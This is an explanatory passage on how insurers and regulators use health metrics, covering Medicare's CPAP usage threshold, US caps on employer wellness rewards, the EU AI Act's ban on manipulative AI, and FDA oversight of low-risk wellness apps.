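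Insurers can turn a metric into a condition of treatment by paying only if the patient meets it. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, has covered a breathing machine for sleep apnoea beyond the first three months only if the patient uses it for at least four hours a night on 70% of nights in a 30-day period, as recorded by the machine. Someone who uses it for three and a half hours every night fails with 105 hours of use, even though four hours on 21 nights, a total of 84, would be enough to pass. Medicare has a fair reason not to pay for unused machines, but the rule puts financial pressure on a patient who finds the mask unbearable, and she may never have agreed to that use of her data.

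Regulators set limits that apply to everyone, including people who would choose otherwise. In the United States, federal rules let employers' health plans reward people for meeting health targets. The reward is generally capped at 30% of the cost of coverage, and plans must offer another way to earn it to people who cannot reasonably meet the target. These rules limit the financial pressure on employees but don't specify how much anyone should care about their weight. The European Union's AI Act has banned manipulative AI that is likely to cause significant harm since February 2025, but an app that talks a user out of a pleasant evening is unlikely to meet that threshold.

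Supervision before release depends on how dangerous the product is. The FDA reviewed the 670G in detail before Medtronic could sell it, but it generally does not enforce its medical device rules against low-risk products that only encourage a healthy lifestyle. A regulator is therefore unlikely to examine the reward in a walking app before people install it. This is reasonable if the app can only send messages and users can silence them, but harder to defend if an insurer sets premiums by the step count, because a user who silences the app would still pay more for walking less.
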